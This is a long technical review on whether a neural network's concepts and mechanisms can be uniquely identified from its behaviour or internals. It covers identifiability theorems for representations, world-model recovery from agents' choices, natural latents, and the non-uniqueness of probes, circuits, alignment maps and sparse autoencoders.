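The experiments are encouraging but indirect. In simulations with known yes-or-no concepts, linear classifiers read the concepts from the learned representations more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. The theory predicts this, since more variables pin down the concepts better. For real models, including Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one concept. For each concept, they computed a direction from the difference within its pair and trained a linear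 classifier. Each classifier lined up with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. But the directions and classifiers came from the same pairs, so we would expect them to line up, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if the account of how concepts generate text were wrong.

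In a follow-up, *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to undo the mixing. They replace the list of all combinations with a separate, much shorter list for each concept, which requires assuming that the context alone almost determines every concept. They then look for a linear transformation of the representation that gives each concept's log probability. They acknowledge that this problem has many solutions, and choose among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any text. They therefore rely on this sparsity assumption, rather than the theorem about outputs, to pick out the individual concepts.

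On the same 27 pairs, the best version's features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised classifiers' estimates, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for features from sparse autoencoders, the usual tool. Across 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new features often did better than the autoencoders' features, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They did better on nearly all of eight further tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. These results suggest the features are useful, but agreement with a classifier is weaker evidence that they are the concepts that generated the text.

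### When outputs are only nearly equal

All of these theorems compare models with identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have nearly equal probabilities and still have very different representations. They measured the gap between the models' probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Training on next-token prediction reduces the same divergence between the data and the model.

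The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In one model, the token vectors are arranged around a circle, and each context vector points towards its most likely token. A second model has the tokens in a different order, and the context vectors move with them. Each context vector still points towards the right token, but the tokens have different neighbours, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. If all the token vectors are then lengthened, in each context both models assign almost all the probability to the same token, so the divergence approaches zero while the context vectors stay as different as before. In one simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the two representations after linear alignment never exceeded 0.001.

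The reason is that the divergence barely reflects differences in the odds of unlikely tokens. Suppose two models both give "Austin" a probability of 99.99 per cent. In the remainder, one might make "Houston" a million times likelier than "teapot", while the other makes them equally likely. The proof of linear identifiability relies on such odds, so an observer who sees only the few most likely tokens can't use the theorem.

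Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged neighbours in networks trained to classify small photographs. In one training run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, yet their representations had a correlation of only 0.55 after alignment. But the divergence between the networks' outputs was about 1.1, so this example shows only that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, which is a weaker point than the theorem's.

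Nielsen and colleagues proved a guarantee using a stricter distance, based on log probabilities, in which rare outputs count as much as common ones. If two models are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. With 1,000 entries, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005, and the photograph classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. In small simulations, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, so the representations of larger models may be more similar than the bound guarantees.

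### The layers before the last

Most of this concerns the final layer, where the question about Dallas has already been answered. The context vector at that layer must determine the odds of "Austin" against every other token. A network that looks up the answer in a table and one that first identifies Texas could have exactly the same final vector for every prompt.

In 2025 Nielsen and colleagues still described identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem. Nelson and colleagues have since proved a partial result. Suppose that two trained networks have the same outputs, and that the layers after some intermediate point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representations at that point then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to

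√(2L + L²).

The error falls slowly as the distortion shrinks. For L = 0.01, the square root is still 0.14. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but in small networks trained on handwritten digits, runs agreed more closely when distortion was lower.

The condition also excludes many of the steps that would appear in an explanation. In the parity example, the last step combines two numbers, a ⊕ b and c, into one. Any smooth function that does this leaves the output unchanged along some direction, so distances in that direction shrink to zero and no finite L is large enough. The same happens whenever later layers discard a distinction made by earlier ones, such as the difference between Dallas and Houston, which a network might discard once it has identified the state.

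## Cases where behaviour does determine a concept

An observer can learn more about a system by giving it goals and watching what it attempts than by only reading its answers. Suppose a robot often has to push a sticky door, which opens with some probability P. We offer the robot a choice between a goal it can achieve only if the door opens often and one it can achieve only if the door opens rarely. If the robot is good at achieving goals, we can learn something about P from its choice. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about any agent that is competent at enough goals in *General agents contain world models*.

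### Recovering an environment from an agent's choices

The agent acts in a *controlled Markov process*, which has a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a). These *transition probabilities* never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. For the robot, s could be the corridor, a the push, and s′ the room behind the door.

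A simple goal specifies some states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose length is its *depth*. A *composite goal* is a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and then reporting the fault. Its depth is that of its longest sequence.

The agent is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history so far. Richens and colleagues call it a *bounded goal-conditioned agent*, with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if every composite goal ψ of depth n or less satisfies

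P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability any policy could reach).

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The definition requires only competence, so it covers agents of any design and doesn't assume they have consistent preferences.

To estimate P, we offer the robot this either-or goal:

- beep, then push the door N times and have it open **at most k** times; or
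- flash a light, then push the door N times and have it open **more than k** times.

The robot returns to the corridor after each push. Its first action, a beep or a flash, shows which alternative it is pursuing. We repeat the offer for each k from 0 to N, find the smallest k for which the robot beeps, and divide that k by N to estimate P.

Suppose P is 0.3 and N is 10. The door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times. An optimal robot therefore flashes for k = 0, 1 and 2 and beeps from k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late, but only where the two alternatives are about equally likely, because the wrong choice elsewhere would make it fail more often than its failure rate allows.

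Each push uses two steps of the sequence and the signal uses one, so N pushes require a depth of n = 2N + 1. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.5/45, so the error is at most about 0.11. This bound is loose. With 25 pushes, the door has a 34.5 per cent chance of opening at most 11 times, so a robot with this failure rate must flash at k = 11. By symmetry, it must beep at k = 13. It therefore switches at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

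The bound shrinks as the depth grows, even for agents that usually fail. With δ = 0.9 and a depth of 5,001, it is about 0.03. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the bound for the robot with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is nearly seven times P, so the robot may treat the event as impossible.

### Agents with narrower goals

Goals that end at the next step reveal much less. An agent can be optimal for all of them if it knows which action is most likely to reach each set of target states. The policy of such an agent puts no bound on any transition probability (Theorem 2). To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider environments where every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whether the shared probability of reaching a given state is 0, 1 or anything between.

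The policy can still reveal how actions compare. If the robot pushes the door instead of pulling it, pushing works at least as often as pulling, though it might work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. An observer who starts with no idea of the transition probabilities learns log₂ m bits for each state, where m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas specifying the probabilities exactly would take infinitely many.

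Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment of this size. Their agents had learned about it from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for goals of depth 600. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the agents had learned little about the environment. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. However, each agent used a built-in model of the environment to choose its actions, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

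### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully see. When the agent chooses at random, recovery is slower and δ must be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between beeping and flashing could succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

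The same paper simplifies the goals. With 25 pushes, the original either-or goal covers more than 33 million sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If P is 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices already place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

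Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that wanders at random will eventually return to the corridor as often as it needs to, and since there is no deadline, wandering is optimal. Its only important decision is whether to beep or flash at the start, and the better choice depends on P. The robot may achieve its goal without knowing it. We can recover P from this choice because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to the robot's observations, which are the same in every state, P would not affect its success and we could not recover P from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open what can be recovered in less extreme cases.

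### Whether the agent "contains" a model

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. Their theorem shows that an observer can calculate one from the policy. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and many readers would expect an agent that contains one to store the probabilities or consult them before acting.

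The robot's policy could instead be a table. For a door with P = 0.5 and 25 pushes, the table might list "flash" for every k up to 11 and "beep" from 12 onwards. The table does not contain the number 0.5, but we can estimate it from where the entries change. Another robot could store P and calculate the chances before each choice. Both robots have the same policy, so the theorem does not distinguish them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

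"Contains" is still a reasonable word for the information. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the conditions, and its only input is the agent's choices, so what it recovers about the door must come from the agent. A probe trained on labelled examples gives less assurance, because it may have learned part of the answer from the labels. The conference version of the paper (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) used "need" instead of "contain" in its title. "Need" is also defensible if it means that such agents need the information, but the theorem doesn't show that they need to represent it in any particular form.

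A critic could object that the result follows mostly from how the theorem defines competence. Each either-or goal is in effect a bet on how often the door will open, so an agent that does well on all of them must estimate that probability accurately. Harwood and colleagues similarly describe success on these goals as equivalent to modelling each transition probability, and they find the class of goals unnatural. The proof needs only a small part of that class, but a robot that is excellent at ordinary tasks might still do badly on bets about 25 pushes of a door. We would have to test it on such bets before applying the theorem.

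### Why goals are harder to recover than probabilities

The observer in these theorems knows the agent's goal, because the observer chose it. This matters because the same choice can reflect different beliefs under different goals. Suppose the robot flashes when k is 12. It expects the door to open more than 12 times if it is trying to succeed, and the opposite if it is trying to fail.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring an agent's goal, expressed as a reward function, from its policy and a known environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the reward requires optimal policies from several environments, much as their theorem requires policies for several goals.

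The ambiguity grows if the agent may also be bad at planning. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a policy as the result of applying a planning method to a reward function. Any reward function then fits any policy if we choose a suitable planning method. For example, an agent that skilfully pursues a reward behaves the same way as one that skilfully avoids the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd combinations of planning method and reward function are about as simple as the sensible one.

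We can separate an agent's beliefs from its goals if we assume the agent is rational enough. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between all possible acts meet certain axioms behaves as if it had a unique set of beliefs and values. His theorem does not show that the agent has learned anything. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and values even to a policy that acts at random. They also describe a variant of their own theorem that assumes the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be wrong. The procedure then recovers that model, but only because the variant assumes the agent has one.

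### Latents that any good explanation must determine

Even agents that only make predictions can share a concept despite using different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. It gives the condition under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

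Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature then has two properties, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** Given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region tell us nothing more about those in the other.
- **Redundancy:** Either X₁ or X₂ alone determines the latent. We can measure the temperature in either region.

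A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, since a good explanation should account for any connection between the observed quantities. They prove that every latent that mediates determines every latent that is redundant. For exact conditions, the argument is short:

1. Alice's latent A is redundant, so we can calculate it from either quantity: A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob agrees that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because he makes the same predictions.
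2. Fix the value of Bob's latent B. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they do not vary.
4. A therefore has a single value for each value of B, so B determines A.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because it mediates trivially. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

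The guarantee does not require Bob's model to have a separate variable for temperature, just as the robot's table need not have an entry for P. If his latent is a complete record of the molecules in one region, he could calculate the temperature from it, but he may never have done so.

The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The more common side is usually the same in both batches, so the majority side is nearly redundant. If every bias is equally likely, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The bias mediates between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

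Many pairs of quantities have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given this shared value. The two-question survey of a population with two hidden classes has no exact natural latent. All four combinations of answers occur, so a function of the first answer can always equal a function of the second only if both functions are constant, and the answers remain correlated given a constant.

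More questions help here, as they did for latent classes. For example, each person might answer two batches of 50 questions, with a 90 per cent chance of "yes" to each question in one class and a 40 per cent chance in the other. Members of the first class will average 45 yeses per batch, and members of the second will average 20. Either batch alone will almost always be enough to identify a person's class, so the class is an approximate natural latent.

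The state a city is in is a natural latent between the name of the state's governor and the name of its capital, if no two governors share a name. Either name is enough to identify the state, and the state determines both names. As before, though, "Austin" labels this latent just as well as "Texas" does.

### Testing whether a model has a map

The Myhill-Nerode theorem defines a state by the continuations that can follow it, so researchers can test whether a model tracks a known set of states by comparing its continuations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with taxi journeys in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and trained transformers on sequences that each contained an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths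 computed after randomly altering the distances, or random walks.

The models' most likely next turn was legal almost every time, and the model trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of journeys it had not seen. But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map of the city. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a player who chooses columns at random without looking at the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

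They therefore used two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, two routes arrive at the same intersection with the same destination, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, the routes lead to different states, and the model is scored on precision, the share of its distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that it makes. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each turn a probability above 1 per cent.

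| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores are hard to interpret. A model trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns, and this lowers its score even if its map is perfect. The compression scores do not have this problem, and even the model trained on random walks failed the compression test half the time.

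When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from that model's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much more accurate, so occasional errors do not explain the result. The models trained on shortest paths also performed poorly with detours. When random legal turns replaced 1 per cent of the first model's turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The random-walk model still completed 74 per cent of its routes when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

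A simple probe could read the current intersection from the activations of all three models more than 90 per cent of the time. The models therefore encoded the location, but their continuations often failed to depend on it consistently. Behaviour can provide evidence against a model having a map even when a probe provides evidence for one.

### From orbits to gravity

The way a model learns something new from a few examples may also reveal its assumptions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits.

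They then trained copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that organised orbits by these quantities should extrapolate similarly for similar states, but this model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained it to predict gravitational force and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. When the predictions came from a comparison model that received the true state, the software found the correct law every time.

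The formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because you can infer little about a planet's mass from its orbit. A light planet and one several times heavier follow almost the same path around the same sun, but the force on the heavier one is several times greater. A model can therefore predict positions perfectly without having the information needed to calculate the force. This affects the results for new solar systems most, but the model also predicted forces badly in our own, where it had seen 1 per cent of the correct answers.

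This problem doesn't arise in the board game Othello, because the moves so far determine the board. Vafa and colleagues gave random labels to boards, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether the models treated move sequences that led to the same board alike and those that led to different boards differently. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these two measures, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

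Learning to predict moves had therefore given the models a coarser concept than the board. But these tests measure how a network adapts when further training changes its weights, so they don't directly show which steps it used to predict moves before that training.

### Concepts that a table could share

We can check whether behaviour could settle a claim about a system by imagining a lookup table that gives the same outputs as the system in every situation the claim covers. If the claim must also be true of the table, it concerns what the system does, and observing enough behaviour can settle it. "The robot chooses as if the door opens about half the time" passes this check, but "the robot calculates the odds before choosing" fails because the table only looks up its outputs.

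All the positive results above concern claims that pass the test. The robot's choices across many goals determine P, a sequence model's continuations determine which routes it treats as leading to the same place, and predictions about two regions of a gas determine the temperature that any good explanation can recover. In each case, the concept is a summary of what the system would do or predict in many situations. Dennett's view makes beliefs identifiable in the same way, by defining them as patterns in behaviour.

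We could tell a model to suppose that Dallas had joined Oklahoma, then ask about the city's governor, laws and state capital. If all the answers changed together, we could conclude that the model treats them as depending on the state, but not that it works out "Texas" before answering "Austin".

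## What measuring and editing a network's internals adds

Researchers with access to a network's internals can record its activations, change some of them partway through a run, and see whether the output changes. The results rule out many explanations that are consistent with the network's input-output behaviour. But when researchers have tested every explanation of a given kind on a small network, more than one has usually fit the evidence.

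### What a probe detects

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. A sufficiently flexible probe would find a ⊕ b, b ⊕ c and a ⊕ c in a layer that only stores the bits a, b and c, because the probe can compute them itself. Restricting the probe to weighted sums prevents this, since no weighted sum of two bits separates equal bits from unequal ones. But even a simple probe can find information that the network has only passed along from its input.

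*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests whether probe results depend on a network's training by comparing trained networks with random ones. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. In the paper's experiment, probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the same layers in the random copies.

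Random layers do this well because they still pass on much of the information in the words. In a small model from the Pythia family, a probe on the word representations before the first layer explained about 45 per cent of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography there, but someone who compared the trained layers only with guessing would have attributed all of the probe's success to them.

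### Testing a step by replacing it

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses some information. In one approach, they look for a *circuit*, a set of the network's units and connections that leads from the inputs to the outputs. They search for one that still gives the network's answers after they remove everything else, and then work out what each unit in it does. In another approach, they start with an explanatory model and use interchange interventions to look for the model's intermediate concepts in the network.

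A parity network could first compute a ⊕ b, b ⊕ c or a ⊕ c and then combine the result with the remaining input, and its input-output behaviour would be the same in each case. Suppose an analyst thinks that one unit stores a ⊕ b. The analyst records the unit's activation on 1 0 0, where a ⊕ b is 1, then runs the network on 0 0 0 with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. If the analyst is right, the output will change from 0 to 1. If the unit held b ⊕ c instead, the output would not change, because b ⊕ c is 0 for both inputs. A second edit, using 0 1 0 in place of 1 0 0, rules out a ⊕ c in the same way.

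Researchers usually try many such replacements. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of replacements for which the network's output matches the explanatory model's prediction.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network to compute the XOR of two bits, using two hidden layers of three units each so that they could test every circuit. Each of 85 circuits gave the right answer for every input when run without the rest of the network. They then read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value had to match the unit's activation. Each circuit allowed 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total. They also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each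 algorithm's steps could be carried out. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

Another XOR network of the same design shows where some of the readings come from. In one circuit, two units in the first layer were most active when both inputs were 0, less active when exactly one input was 1, and least active when both were 1. A logic gate has only two values, so an analyst has to divide this range in two. A unit detects "both" if the division falls between the two lower levels of activity, and "neither" if it falls between the two higher ones. Either unit can be read as detecting "both" and the other as detecting "neither", and the circuit computes XOR under both readings.

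Interchange interventions on the whole network were more decisive, since the second unit detected "both" in all 12 mappings that passed. The count of 12 overstates how much the mappings disagree, because they came from four formulas for XOR that form two pairs. The formulas within each pair differ only in exchanging 0 and 1 at some steps, which is label switching. The two pairs, however, describe different computations. In one, the network computes XOR from "both" and "neither" and then stops, while in the other it combines the result with "neither" again. The mappings also disagree about which of two units detects "neither".

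As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These figures leave out networks in which Méloux and colleagues found no valid explanation. But they searched only circuits that omit at least 30 per cent of the network, so the true number of readings is higher.

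When networks with three units per layer were trained on one to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and further gates made no clear difference. The likely reason is that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity to duplicate its steps. Extra tasks also ruled out reasoning shortcuts in the digit example, but they did so because their answers constrained the concepts.

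Other changes to training helped less. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places in the network where each could be located. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this small may be a poor guide to language models, but they found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 working circuits if it has any.

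### Maps that fit random networks

Researchers look for concepts spread across many units by using an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new variables. They replace the value of one of these variables with its value from another run, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations.

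Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, under conditions they consider reasonable. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that every possible output follows from some activations in each layer. (There must also be a countable number of inputs, and enough units in a suitable order to hold the algorithm's steps.)

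The first condition means that the activations identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's intermediate values for that input, even if the network never computes them. The second condition means that, after a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The interchange test therefore succeeds even though the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

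This can happen in practice too. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their explanatory model finds the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. With a flexible enough map, this explanatory model reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these language models, since they can't do the task. In a second task, the input is two pairs of vectors, and the correct output is "true" if the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both, and "false" otherwise. A flexible map exceeded 80 per cent on random networks in this task.

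As in ICA, any uniqueness comes from the restriction to linear functions, so we need a reason to believe that restriction is justified. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. They see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

Their results do suggest that simpler maps are more informative. The largest model they tested began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, so its good fit didn't depend on what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and a linear map came close only at the end.

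### Queries, explanations and errors

To make such choices explicit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three things: a set of queries about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and an error measure D. The queries have weights that reflect how much each matters. If N(q) is the network's answer to query q and e(q) is the answer that explanation e gives, the best explanation minimises

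L(e) = the weighted average of D(N(q), e(q)) over all queries q.

The task is identifiable if only one explanation does this, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore, such as labels.

| Method | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear functions of the activations | Share of wrong labels |
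| Circuit search | What does the network output? | Parts of the network, run with the rest removed | Difference between output probabilities |
| Interchange interventions | What does the network output after this replacement? | Ways to match named steps with activations | Share of wrong predictions |

The paper's smallest example is a network that copies one input bit to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits reproduce the network's output for every input: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the last but doesn't decide between A and B, which are as interchangeable as a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c were.

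Suppose we also set A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone would output 0, so we can rule that circuit out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

An explanation fits exactly only if it answers every query correctly, so adding queries can rule out exact fits but never create new ones. This doesn't hold for approximate fits. If no admissible explanation answers every query correctly, new queries can make the best approximation one that did worse on the old queries. Enlarging the class of explanations can only add exact fits, as it did when Sutter and colleagues allowed nonlinear maps.

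The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. *Underspecification* means that many models predict the data equally well and the data don't show which reflects the network's mechanism. For example, flexible probes for a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c can both succeed on a layer that computes neither. *Overdetermination* means that the network contains several mechanisms, like units A and B, that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers have found signs of this in language models, where removing an apparently important component may change nothing because others compensate.

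The recommended remedy for underspecification is to admit fewer explanations, for example by limiting how flexible a probe can be. For overdetermination, it is to use more targeted interventions, because a stricter preference for small circuits would only hide one of the mechanisms. In the example, we knew which two edits would reveal both units. In a large network, the active mechanisms may differ from one prompt to the next, and how to find the right edits is unsolved.

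### Matching a claim to its evidence

Even a well-designed test can lead to a claim that is too strong. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims about networks into three levels by the evidence each level requires, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

| Level | Finding | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Activations in this layer predict whether the model refuses | That the layer computes refusal |
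| Interventional | Replacing these activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | That this is the only refusal mechanism, or that it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, a particular change would have made it refuse | That the same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown. For example, researchers might remove a circuit, find that behaviour changes, and then call it "the circuit" for that behaviour, although another circuit might also produce it. Joshi and colleagues call these mismatches potential gaps, because verbs such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a causal claim.

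They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because anyone with access to a network can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. We would need to know which activations represent harmfulness before we could find out what the model would have done if it had represented a prompt as more harmful and nothing else had changed.

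### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for concepts in activations without listing the concepts in advance. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually more than the layer has units, and represents each set of activations as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or *feature*, corresponds to one concept.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that the same autoencoder can extract very different features from the same data when only the random seed changes, citing Leask and colleagues (2025) and Paulo and Belrose (2025). Locatello and colleagues had earlier found a similar dependence on the seed in VAEs. Because the features differ, increasing a concept's value will change the network's activations differently depending on the seed. Even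 readable features may not reflect anything the model has learned, since Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights.

Squires and Ravikumar show when a sparse dictionary is unique. Let the activations be z = Gc, where each column of G is a direction and c lists how active each concept is, with at most s concepts active at once. The directions and concepts are identifiable, up to order and scale, if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent and the data cover all combinations of s concepts. Two explanations of the same activations use at most s directions each, so subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero. If those directions are independent, the two explanations must be the same.

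For example, a network might represent three concepts as three directions in a plane. If only one concept is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines through the origin, and we can read the directions off a plot. If two concepts can be active at once, the activations fill the whole plane and the lines are no longer visible. The independence condition fails here because three directions in a plane are never independent.

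In a layer with thousands of units, randomly chosen directions would easily meet this condition for a few dozen active concepts. The requirement that all combinations occur is harder to satisfy. If a model's "Dallas" feature is never active without its "Texas" feature, an autoencoder can replace "Dallas" with a single direction for both. The usual sparse autoencoders impose neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

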